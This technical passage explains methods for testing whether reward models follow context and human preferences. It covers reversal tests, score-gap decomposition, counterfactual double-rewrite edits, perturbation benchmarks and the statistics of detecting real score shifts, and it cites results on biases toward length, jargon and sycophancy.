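An explicit instruction is also the easiest case for a reward model. A model may score the short answer higher when the prompt asks for one sentence, yet still score long summaries higher when the prompt doesn't mention length. The preference in the running example is unstated, so the tester also needs prompts for related tasks that leave the requirement out. For these prompts, people need to choose again between the same two responses to establish which one should score higher.

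## Testing whether preferences reverse when the context calls for it

Each item in a reversal test pairs the same two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, with two contexts, $c_1$ and $c_2$. Testers select items for which people chose $y_1$ in $c_1$ and $y_2$ in $c_2$. The context may be the prompt, a written criterion or information about the rater. These human choices provide a right answer in both contexts, which a test with random replacement prompts lacks.

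### Scoring both contexts together

A reward model that ignores the context gives the two responses the same score gap in both contexts, so it picks the same response each time. Barring ties, it is right exactly once per item, and its accuracy is 50% whichever responses it favours. Random guessing also gets 50% on average, but the share of items on which a model is right in *both* contexts distinguishes the two.

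| Behaviour | Accuracy | Right in both contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the context | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin in each context | 50% | 25% |
| Always reverses, in a random direction | 50% | 50% |
| Reverses as people do | 100% | 100% |

If a model's accuracy averages $a$ over the two contexts, the share of items it gets right in both is between $2a-1$ (or zero, if that is negative) and $a$. For example, a model with 75% average accuracy could be right in both contexts on half to three quarters of the items.

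The labels also need to be reliable. In the length example, 80% of raters prefer the longer explanation and 80% prefer the shorter summary. If each label is one rater's choice, a perfect model matches both labels only $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$ of the time, while a model that always picks the longer response matches both $0.8 \times 0.2 = 16\%$ of the time instead of never. Using the majority choice of several raters removes most of this noise.

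### Results on pairs that reverse

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built an early dataset of this kind in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the prompts, responses and contexts. In one item, the user asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, and the other covers economics. The context is either a written criterion, such as whether the response considers the economic impact on the food industry, or a scenario, such as a student preparing for a business studies competition. Human judgments matched the intended preference for 97% of 100 sampled criteria and 95% of 100 sampled scenarios.

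| Model | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13B) | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Mistral RM, fine-tuned on reversals | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

UltraRM and Mistral RM are ordinary scalar reward models, so such models could already make good use of a written criterion in 2024. The fine-tuned model's scores are nearly perfect partly because it was trained on items from the same generator as the test items. But fine-tuning also raised accuracy on Multifaceted Bench, a dataset from other researchers, from 67.9% to 78.7%.

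These figures are accuracies, not the share of pairs a model gets right in both contexts. A scalar model without context would score 50% if the test included both contexts for every pair. UltraRM scored 52.3%, so the test probably leaves some out. If the missing contexts are as hard as the included ones, GPT-4 Turbo's 74.8% accuracy on scenarios implies that it gets between about 50% and 75% of pairs right in both contexts.

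In *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) measured the both-right share directly by testing 25 models as judges of responses to prompts that include an image. Three people compared each pair of responses on one criterion at a time, such as completeness or factual accuracy. These comparisons produced 782 conflicts in which people preferred one response on one criterion and the other response on another.

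| Judge | Accuracy, open-ended tasks | Both right, open-ended | Accuracy, reasoning tasks | Both right, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 69.7% | 43.1% | 80.9% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o | 69.6% | 44.9% | 69.8% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5 | 68.5% | 38.5% | 77.4% | 56.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.4% | 17.3% | 55.3% | 25.6% |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 55.2% | 8.4% | 59.5% | 13.2% |

The accuracy columns also include criteria that don't conflict. UnifiedReward-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained to judge responses, is slightly over 50% accurate, but it gets both conflicting criteria right much less often than a coin toss would, because it usually picks the same response for both. On 83.5% of the open-ended prompts with a conflict, it never changed its verdict between the conflicting criteria. Scores are probably lower than they would be on typical pairs, because the researchers discarded pairs when three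 strong models agreed on which response was better overall. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier.

High accuracy on written criteria doesn't always show that preferences reverse. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 50 written principles, but ten language models wrote new responses for each combination of principle and prompt, so the test doesn't compare the same responses under different principles. A model could beat 50% on such a test by rewarding general quality.

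Preferences that depend on the rater are also difficult for reward models. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) gave reward models a full description of a user's values and preferred style. None exceeded 75% accuracy, although the researchers had selected only pairs whose correct answer was recognisable from the relevant context. Generative judges did better with descriptions of values, while scalar models did better with descriptions of style.

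### Three causes of failure

Suppose a model picks the longer response for both explanations and summaries. Let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be its score gaps, $r(c,y_1) - r(c,y_2)$, in the two contexts. We can split them into a default $d$ and a shift $s$:

$$d = \frac{G_1 + G_2}{2}, \qquad s = \frac{G_1 - G_2}{2},$$

so that $G_1 = d + s$ and $G_2 = d - s$. The model is right in both contexts exactly when $s > |d|$. In other words, the context has to shift the gap by more than the size of the default. Here are three invented models that all fail:

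| | Gap, explanation | Gap, summary | Default $d$ | Shift $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' choices | 1.39 | −1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Model that doesn't read the context | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model that gives it too little weight | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Model with an overriding default | 3.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

All three models make the same choices, so a tester needs the scores to tell them apart. (For a judge that gives only verdicts, the tester can run it repeatedly and convert the share of wins into a gap.)

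If a model doesn't use the context, the gap changes no more than it does when the tester only rewords the context. A formatting error could also cause this and is worth ruling out first. If the model gives the context too little weight, the gap moves in the right direction but by less than human choices imply, and the model fails even on pairs where its default is weak. More forceful wording or more examples should then produce more reversals. If a default overrides the context, the gap moves by about the right amount and the failures are concentrated on pairs where the default is strong. A negative $s$ would suggest that the model has misinterpreted the context.

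These comparisons assume that the model's scores are on the same scale as the raters' log-odds, which a tester can check on ordinary pairs. Weak weighting and a strong default can also occur together.

### Contexts that oppose a strong default

A reward model can score high on Pitis and colleagues' reversal data without giving the context much weight. They designed the responses so that neither is better without the context. The model's default preference is therefore probably small on most pairs, and a small shift is enough to reverse it.

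In a harder test, they took ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena and added a criterion that asked for bad examples and told the model to rate poor responses higher. A model that fully followed this criterion would reverse its usual rankings.

| Model | Agreement with people, no criterion | With the "bad examples" criterion | After full reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13B) | 77.1% | 71.9% | 22.9% |
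| Mistral RM (7B) | 77.6% | 64.8% | 22.4% |
| Mistral RM, fine-tuned on reversals | 77.2% | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 39.3% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 77.8% | 35.2% | 22.2% |

UltraRM's preferences hardly changed, and even the fine-tuned model got only about halfway to a full reversal. A strong default preference could explain this, but so could the unusual criterion, since models may give less weight to unfamiliar instructions. The scores themselves would help distinguish these explanations.

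In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested how judges' default preferences affected their accuracy on pairs that people had labelled under written criteria. They first recorded each judge's preference without the criterion, then measured its accuracy with the criterion. Accuracy was lower on items where the default conflicted with the human label than on items where it matched, by 26.32% for GPT-4o-mini and 18.50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jin and colleagues don't say whether these are percentage points or relative changes. If GPT-4o-mini scored 85% on the matching items, for example, it would score about 59% on the conflicting ones if the figure is in percentage points, and 63% if it is a relative change.

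Defaults may not explain all of the drop. An item with a wrong label or a subtle difference between responses is more likely to end up in the conflicting group, and the judge is also more likely to misjudge it when given the criterion. A reversal test avoids this problem by using the same pair in two contexts. If the model has a default, that default agrees with people's preference in one context and conflicts with it in the other.

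Training on general preferences may make a model worse at following written criteria. Jin and colleagues trained one model on general preference pairs alone and another on the same pairs plus pairs with written criteria. On text responses, accuracy under written criteria was 62.3% for the first model and 85.8% for the second. The starting model scored 74.0%, but it wrote out comparisons while the trained models gave scores, so the drop to 62.3% might come from the change of format. The difference between the two trained models is more informative, although the second also had more training data.

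### When the context is a rater's past choices

A personalised reward model can receive a user's earlier choices as context. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave such models four earlier comparisons by a simulated user, each with a chosen and a rejected response. They then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in some comparisons without changing the text. They kept a swap only if the rules defining the simulated users implied the opposite preference on the new pair of responses.

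The flip rate is the share of initially correct predictions that reverse after the swap. It averaged 14.05% for models that read the earlier comparisons as part of their input. Random guessing would give a flip rate of 50%, and a model that ignored the comparisons would have a rate of zero.

Because the flip rate covers only predictions that started out correct, multiplying it by accuracy gives the both-right share. In one dataset, the simulated users valued either helpfulness or honesty. The smaller model was right on 53.3% of the test pairs and had a flip rate of 6.8%, so its both-right share was roughly 4%. (This is approximate because not every pair had a valid swap.)

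The comparisons did have some effect on the models. On the same dataset, adding them raised the smaller model's accuracy on its training pairs from 48% to 97%. Since accuracy on new pairs was only 53%, the comparisons may mostly have helped the model recognise individual training items. The text of the earlier responses affected the scores, but which response the user had chosen hardly affected them. A test that only checked whether the context changed the scores would have missed this difference.

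Telling the model to pay attention to the labels didn't reliably help. The flip rate rose from 6.8% to 9.0% on one dataset and fell from 20.8% to 8.2% on another.

Wang and colleagues' own method temporarily adjusts some of the model's weights for each user, so that responses resembling the chosen ones score higher and those resembling the rejected ones score lower. Its average flip rate was 77.81%. For a simplified version, they prove that reversing all the labels exactly reverses the adjustment's effect, so if the original labels change the score gap between two responses from $G_0$ to $G_0 + \Delta$, the reversed labels change it to $G_0 - \Delta$. In that version, a correct prediction can fail to flip only if $G_0$ is at least as large as the shift $\Delta$.

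The models in this study had only 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and four comparisons may be too few to outweigh their defaults. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) also reversed the labels of example comparisons, and found that its reward model followed the reversed preference more as it was given more examples. We would expect this from a model that detects which preference the examples show but needs several of them to override its default.

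### Reversed rubrics

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the written criterion for a judge that marks one response at a time. For each of 1,000 medical conversations, they had a language model write the opposite of a criterion and kept the response the same. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict for only 16.8% of the responses written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by LLaMA.

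Most of the unchanged verdicts were "violates". The judge gave this verdict under both the original and the reversed criterion for 82.4% of Gemma's responses and 64.7% of LLaMA's. Given the judge's overall rates of "violates", the verdict would still change for about 17% of Gemma's responses and 33% of LLaMA's if the two verdicts on each response were unrelated. The observed rates of change are almost the same, so the changed verdicts are little evidence that the judge followed the criterion.

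However, a response can violate both a criterion and its opposite. For example, a response that never mentions ambulances violates both "urges the patient to call an ambulance" and "advises against calling an ambulance". Some of the repeated "violates" verdicts may therefore be right. Comparing two responses reduces this problem, because the tester can choose a pair in which each response satisfies a different criterion. The judge is also small and old by the standards of late 2026, so these results may not apply to current judges.

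### Written criteria and unwritten conditions

Newer models can follow explicit rules very well. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) told model judges which of two responses was better on each of five criteria. If each response was better on at least one criterion, the judges were supposed to decline to pick a winner. Six models without step-by-step reasoning broke this rule in 9% to 81% of these cases. In a similar test, three models with reasoning switched on broke it only twice in 9,720 judgments.

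It is harder to assess whether a judge follows a rule when the rule is incomplete. In another test, the judges read the actual responses, and the rubric didn't specify how to trade off the criteria. In 29.8% of 400 cases where the criteria conflicted, GPT-6.1-sol, a recent OpenAI model, picked a winner without stating the trade-off it had assumed. Those choices might match what people want, but the rubric couldn't be the reason they do.

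Even a complete rule may not reproduce a particular rater's preferences. Pan and colleagues applied the same rule to human scores, without an AI judge. Across 2,707 comparisons, the result contradicted a rater's overall choice 0.6% of the time when they used that rater's own scores on each criterion, and 28.8% of the time when they used the average of other raters' scores. One possible reason is that people who agree that clarity matters may still disagree about which response is clearer.

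In the length example, the preference for short summaries is unwritten, so the model has to infer it from the prompt. Pitis and colleagues give a formula that separates this from following a stated context. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true gap in context $c$, let $\hat\Delta_c$ be the model's gap when someone states that context, and let $\hat c$ be the context that the model assumes when nobody does. Then

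$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|.$$

The first term on the right is the error that remains when the input states the context. The second is how much the model's gap changes because it assumes the wrong context. Suppose the true gap between a long and a short summary is $-1.39$. A model gives a gap of $-1.2$ when the input states that people want short summaries, but $+1.3$ when it doesn't. The first term is 0.19 and the second is 2.5. A test with written criteria measures only the first term, so this model would do well on it and still reward long summaries in use.

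Pitis and colleagues' results suggest that models have difficulty inferring what matters from a scenario. Their criteria and scenarios apply to the same pairs of responses, but only the scenarios require this inference. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 90.1% with criteria to 74.8% with scenarios, and every other model they tested also did worse with scenarios.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) studies a preference that depends on the passages supplied with a legal question. The better response answers the question if the passages contain the evidence, and otherwise says that the evidence is insufficient. Without extra training, the models tested did only slightly better than chance on an existing general benchmark of this kind. The paper's legal benchmark isn't a strict reversal test, because the candidate responses were generated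 separately for each set of passages. A strict test would keep one answer and one refusal fixed while swapping the passages.

A tester can run the reversal test for the length preference twice on the same pairs. The first run uses ordinary requests for explanations and summaries, without mentioning length. The second adds a written criterion stating which length people prefer for that kind of request.

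| Both right without the criterion | Both right with it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Usually | Usually | The model has learned the preference for these kinds of prompt |
| Rarely | Usually | It can follow the preference but doesn't infer it from the prompt |
| Rarely | Rarely | It ignores or underweights the context, or a default overrides it |
| Usually | Rarely | It has learned the preference but handles written criteria badly |

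In the second case, a developer could add the criterion to the reward model's input, but someone would first have to find out what people prefer for each kind of prompt.

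## Changing one attribute and holding the rest fixed

The tests so far kept two responses fixed and changed the prompt or other context. A tester can also keep the prompt fixed and change one attribute of the response. The change in score is the attribute's effect for that prompt, and people can choose between the two texts to show what the effect should be. In the length example, lengthening a response should raise its score if the prompt asks for an explanation and lower it if the prompt asks for a summary.

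### Why average scores mislead

The easiest way to estimate an attribute's effect is to subtract the average score of responses without it from the average score of responses with it. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) call this the naive estimate in *RATE*. It can be large even if the attribute has no effect on the reward model's score. For example, if the negative responses in a dataset contain more typos, a model that penalizes only typos will appear to penalize negativity.

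The naive estimate also compares responses to different prompts, and scores for different prompts can have different offsets. Suppose length has no effect on a model's scores, but the model scores all explanations 3 points higher than all summaries. If 80% of the long responses and 20% of the short ones are explanations, the long responses average $0.8 \times 3 = 2.4$ points above the summary level and the short ones average 0.6 points above it. The naive estimate of the length effect is then 1.8 points, although the true effect is zero.

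Simple averages of human choices have a similar problem. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a dataset used to train reward models. When only one response in a pair contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. But when the researchers had a language model add jargon to responses, people chose the version with more jargon only 20.9% of the time. The prompts and raters were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a likely reason for the gap is that jargon in ordinary data often comes with expertise, which people do like.

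### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues define the quantity they want as an average treatment effect. For a prompt $X$, let $Y(1)$ be a response with the attribute and $Y(0)$ the same response without it, identical in every other way. With $R$ for the reward model's score,

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0))\big].$$

They also define this average separately for responses that originally had the attribute (the ATT) and those that lacked it (the ATU). The two can differ. For example, writers tend to put jokes where they fit, so removing those jokes may lower the reward more than adding jokes to other responses would raise it.

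Each response exists in only one version, so a language model has to write a second with the attribute changed. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o, with instructions such as "Adjust this response so it's longer, but change *nothing* else." But GPT-4o also corrects typos and tidies formatting without being asked, so comparing the original with the rewrite measures the combined effect of the attribute and these other changes.

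Their solution is to rewrite the response a second time and ignore the original's score:

1. Take a response and record whether it has the attribute.
2. Rewrite it to have the opposite value.
3. Rewrite the result back to the original value.
4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it.
5. Average these differences over many responses.

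As an invented example, suppose a response with typos and without a given attribute scores 0. The attribute adds 0.5 to the score, and every rewrite also fixes typos, which adds 0.3.

| Starting response | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Estimate from one rewrite | Estimate from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the attribute | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
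| Lacks the attribute | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 − 0 = 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |

If 80% of the responses start with the attribute, a single rewrite gives $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$ on average. If only 20% do, it gives 0.68. With an even split, the errors happen to cancel and it gives 0.5. The double rewrite gives 0.5 each time because both texts it compares have had their typos fixed.

One of Reber and colleagues' published samples shows the same pattern. The original is a short answer about the history of first-person shooter games, written without capital letters. The reward model ArmoRM scored it 0.117, a longer rewrite 0.155, and a shortened version of that rewrite 0.147. The estimated effect of length is 0.038 when the longer rewrite is compared with the original, but 0.007 when it is compared with the shortened rewrite. Most of the apparent reward for length probably came from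 the better writing.

### When the side effects cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. They divide a response's features into the attribute $W$, features $Z$ that rewriting never changes, such as the topic, and features $\xi$ that it may change, such as typos. The first assumption is that the new $\xi$ comes from the same distribution whichever way the rewrite changes the attribute. The second is that the score is a sum of two parts, $f$ and $g$,

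$$R = f(X,W,Z) + g(X,\xi),$$

so the value of the changed features doesn't depend on the attribute. The difference between the two rewrites is then

$$f(X,1,Z) - f(X,0,Z) + g(X,\xi_1) - g(X,\xi_0),$$

where $\xi_1$ and $\xi_0$ are the changeable features of the rewrites with and without the attribute. The last two terms have the same average, so they cancel and leave the attribute's effect.

The first assumption is doubtful for length. Lengthening a response often adds facts, and shortening it removes them. If those facts raise the score by 0.2 and length itself raises it by 0.5, the double rewrite gives an estimate of 0.7 for length alone. A published sample shows something similar for sentiment. Asked to make a response negative, GPT-4o turned a list of what a criminal justice degree can do into a list of what it is *unable* to do, and the second rewrite turned it back. The original scored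 0.107, the negative version 0.039 and the second rewrite 0.109, so positive sentiment appears to add 0.070. But the negative version also makes different claims, and the double rewrite doesn't cancel out their effect because the claims change each time the sentiment does.

If the second assumption fails, the estimate applies only to polished text. An attribute might be worth 0.5 in clean prose and 0.1 in prose full of typos, and the double rewrite would then give 0.5 for a dataset full of typos. Such an interaction between attributes needs its own test. Reber and colleagues present the assumptions only as conditions under which the method works, to show that imperfect rewrites can give a correct estimate.

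Comparing the scores of the originals with those of their second rewrites is an easy way to check for side effects. The attribute has the same value in both, so any overall shift comes from something else. ArmoRM's scores shifted visibly when the researchers rewrote HH-RLHF responses to change their sentiment. Such a shift rules out using a single rewrite, but the double rewrite remains valid because it is designed to cancel these changes.

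### Tests with a known answer, and results on real reward models

To test the method, Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. They then estimated how much starting with a vowel changed the score from the reward model FsfairX. This effect should be close to zero. As they added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. One review with typos scored −7.6 and both of its rewrites scored −5.6, so the estimated effect for that review is −2.0 with a single rewrite and zero with a double rewrite.

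In another test, the researchers replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, because a review's length should hardly affect its sentiment score. The naive estimate of length's effect grew as they selected data in which positive reviews were longer. The single-rewrite estimate drifted below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate again stayed near zero.

Typo correction is a side effect the method can easily handle, because GPT-4o corrects typos in both directions. Neither test shows how the method performs when lengthening adds content that shortening removes.

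On three real reward models, the naive estimates were much larger than the double-rewrite ones for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the "length bias" attributed to reward models may come from how people measured it. OffsetBias was designed to correct biases in FsfairX, including a bias towards length, but it improved on FsfairX less than the naive estimate implied. It may also have started to penalise complexity.

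A reward model with a small average effect of length may still not match people's preferences. Reber and colleagues measured this effect on film reviews and on ELI5, a dataset of explanations. If people prefer longer explanations, length should have a positive effect on the reward in ELI5. The average could also hide opposite effects under different prompts, as averages can in conjoint experiments, so a tester should estimate the effect and collect human judgments separately for each kind of prompt.

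### Comparing the effect with people's choices

A nonzero effect is an error only if it differs from people's preferences on the same matched pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues made this comparison for five attributes: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used the double rewrite to produce 100 pairs for each attribute, and three people judged each pair. They tested four reward models trained on the same public dataset, along with three general language models acting as judges.

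The reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time. This strong preference was close to people's, and the models disagreed with the majority of raters on only 12.6% of those pairs. The models' preference for length was much weaker but further from people's: they chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while raters chose it only 33.7% of the time. The models were nearly neutral about jargon, but this was also a mismatch, because they chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time and people chose it 20.9% of the time. Averaged over all five attributes, the reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half.

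The sycophancy results show why matching an average isn't enough. The reward models scored the more agreeable version higher nearly as often as people preferred it, but they disagreed with the majority of people on 40.6% of pairs. If people and a model each chose that version half the time, independently, they would disagree on 50%. The models may therefore reward agreement in the wrong places, as we would expect if they had learned how often people like it but not when.

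The human labels for single pairs are noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues count a 3–0 vote as full agreement and a 2–1 vote as two thirds. Three raters choosing at random would average $\tfrac14 \times 1 + \tfrac34 \times \tfrac23 = 75\%$ on this measure, or slightly less if some answered "tie". The actual raters scored 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length, so even a perfect reward model would often disagree with their majority. The overall rates are more reliable. With 100 pairs, the standard error of the 33.7% for length is about 5 points, far smaller than the difference between people and models. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but Bharadwaj and colleagues judged those pairs themselves because the questions required expert knowledge.

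The language models used as judges had a different problem with sycophancy, choosing the more agreeable response about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models by training them on edited pairs, in which the rejected response had more of the unwanted attribute. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

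| Attribute | Change in how often models choose the edited version | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change in RewardBench scores. But only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clear. The models' overall rates for structure and sycophancy had not been too high, so lowering them may have made the models slightly worse. The training pairs treated each attribute as a fault, whether or not people disliked it.

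The length pairs also answer only part of the question in the running example. The prompts were single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, so the results suggest that people dislike padding in answers to short questions. Testing whether people and models differ about long summaries would require pairs written for requests to summarise.

### Edits that should make no difference

For some edits, the tester can predict people's preferences without asking them. Extra spaces around punctuation, for example, shouldn't change which of two answers is better. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 such changes to RewardBench, including paraphrases, typos and irrelevant additions, and tested whether reward models still ranked the better response higher. They looked mainly at rankings because an edit can justify lower scores without changing which response is better. Wrapping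 both responses in quotation marks, for instance, makes them slightly worse by the same amount.

The table shows accuracy before and after five of the changes. The first two models give scores, and the third is a language model that picks the better response.

| Change | Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | InternLM2-20B | Skywork-Critic-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% → 91% | 89% → 89% | 93% → 92% |
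| Paraphrase of prompt and responses | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Swapped answer formats in maths | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |
| "# bad" after each line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 96% → 94% | 99% → 99% |
| "# bad" on the correct program, "# good" on the wrong one | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |

In RewardBench's maths problems, every correct solution puts its answer in a box and every incorrect one puts it under a heading. Skywork-Llama's accuracy fell by 22 points when the researchers swapped the two formats, so it had partly relied on the box to identify correct solutions. InternLM2's accuracy didn't fall.

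The last two rows show a limit of ranking tests. Adding the same comment to both programs hardly affects accuracy, but adding opposite comments greatly reduces it. A fixed penalty for "# bad" cancels out when both responses receive it, just as a prompt's offset does. A tester therefore has to edit just one response in the pair to measure an attribute's effect.

The losses on paraphrases are harder to interpret because a language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a few by hand. If a paraphrase damaged the better response, the reward model's change in ranking was correct. The reward models also date from 2024. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores cut the average loss on ordinary chat prompts from 15.3 to 7.9 points. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses the same benchmark to compare other training methods.

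### Telling a real shift from noise

Accuracy changes only when an edit reverses a ranking, so it misses edits that only shrink the gap between the two responses' scores. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the model's confidence in the response people prefer, which is the logistic function of the score gap. For each pair, it subtracts the confidence after an edit from the confidence before it, then tests whether the average fall is larger than chance would produce.

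If an edit has no systematic effect, a fall of 0.1 on some pair is as likely as a rise of 0.1. The test therefore flips the sign of each difference at random, recomputes the test statistic (the average fall divided by its standard error), and repeats this $B$ times. If $c$ of the shuffled statistics are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{c+1}{B+1}.$$

With 9,999 shuffles, of which 49 reach the observed value, $p$ is 0.005.

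A statistically significant effect can be too small to matter. Suppose confidence falls by an average of 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 2,500 pairs, the fall is five standard errors from zero, but few developers would care about it. Zang and colleagues therefore also report an effect size, the average fall divided by its standard deviation (0.1 in this example), and count a model as failing only if the effect size also exceeds a margin chosen by the tester. Testing many edits raises the chance of at least one false alarm. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, that chance is 40% if no edit has any effect. Zang and colleagues adjust their thresholds to limit the expected share of false alarms among the failures they report.

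They applied ten edits to 26 reward models, five to the prompts and five to the responses. On chat prompts, replacing words with synonyms significantly reduced the confidence of 20 models, translating the responses significantly reduced it for 22, and adding typos to the prompt significantly reduced it for 11. Four models showed no significant drop in confidence for any edit.

Some of these falls may not be errors. If someone asks a question in English and both answers are in another language, raters may care less which one they get, and a smaller gap would then be correct. A synonym can also have the wrong tone or meaning. The test is also one-sided, so it would miss an edit that made the model too confident. A tester could address both problems by using the same procedure to compare the model's shift with the shift in people's choices.

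Zang and colleagues did find a link with later training. They used each of ten of the reward models to train two chatbots, one with ordinary data and one with edited prompts and responses. The chatbot trained with edited data beat the other less often when the reward model had larger falls in confidence, with a rank correlation of −0.881. The correlation is strong but comes from only ten reward models, five chosen for low risk and five for high.

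### Whether stated reasons predict score changes

The methods above require the tester to choose an attribute in advance. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to suggest attributes. The model takes two responses, labelled by which one scored higher, and produces short reasons such as "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity."

A reason can sound plausible without having affected the score, so He and colleagues test each one with two edits. They add the feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and remove it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score. They then train the explainer to prefer reasons that pass both tests. The table shows results for FsfairX on new pairs.

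| Source of reasons | Adding raises the score | Removing lowers it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| RewardExplainer (Qwen3-4B) | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |

Training helped a lot, but more than half of the reasons still failed at least one test. By contrast, a language model given only a reason and the two responses correctly identified the higher-scoring response 91.6% of the time. The reasons described how the responses differed much better than they predicted what would change the score.

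Both tests compare an original with a single rewrite, so general polishing can affect them. In the worked example, adding the attribute raises the score by 0.8, while removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. An edit that only polished the text would pass the first test and fail the second. Requiring both is therefore a reasonable safeguard, but it doesn't correct the size of the effect, and an edit with random effects on the score would still pass both tests about a quarter of the time.

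He and colleagues list six potential biases of one reward model, including preferences for padding, confident wording and mentions of related topics. The researchers chose these features because they seemed unrelated to the quality of a response, not because people had rejected them in matched comparisons. One example adds precision and recall, two other measures of performance, to an answer about a model's accuracy. Some users would find that useful, so calling a preference for it a bias requires human judgments, which the list doesn't include.

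### Checking the edits

All of these estimates depend on the quality of the edits, and automatic ratings of edits can be too high. He and colleagues had two language models, one of which had written the edits, rate them from 1 to 10, and the averages were all above 9. In one published example, an edit meant to add a reference to the source of the information changed "FM system" to "According to the statement, FM systems.", so it also corrected "system" to "systems". The score rose from −1.82 to −0.62, and we can't tell how much of the increase came from the reference.

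A program can catch some side effects by checking that an edit preserved things like numbers, names and code. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) uses automatic checks to discard bad edits before measuring what influences a panel of model judges. It also shows that its estimates are accurate only if the errors from imperfect edits are small compared with the effect. An imperfect rewrite may therefore be good enough to detect a large preference for lists but not a slight one about tone.

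People should check that the two texts differ only in the target attribute. Raters can compare the texts, without knowing which one was edited, and say which is longer, clearer, more formal or more accurate. It is better if these raters don't also make the preference judgments, because Hosking and colleagues found that flaws in one attribute affect how people rate the others.

Two examples from Bharadwaj and colleagues would probably fail such a check. Their longer response about exercise adds jogging, a daily duration and cortisol levels, so it has more facts and jargon as well as more words. Their vague response is a list of topics with headings, while the specific one is in paragraphs. Since the reward models strongly favored lists, some of their apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for formatting.

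Even if making a response vaguer also turns it into a list, the comparison can still show that the model and people disagree, because both judged the same two texts. If people prefer the specific paragraphs and the model prefers the vague list, the model is wrong about that pair whatever the reason. But the reason matters for fixing the model, since training against vagueness may do little if the model was responding to the list format.

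Some attributes can't change alone even in principle. Making an answer more helpful means adding information, correcting a mistake or explaining something better, each of which is a separate attribute. Reber and colleagues note that a different rewriting instruction effectively defines a different attribute. "More helpful" and "more helpful, with additional relevant information" will produce different texts and perhaps different effects. Other attributes, such as sentiment, make sense only for some responses. When GPT-4o had to make a neutral question about folding clothes sound negative, it wrote a question about whether the user wanted them "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square".

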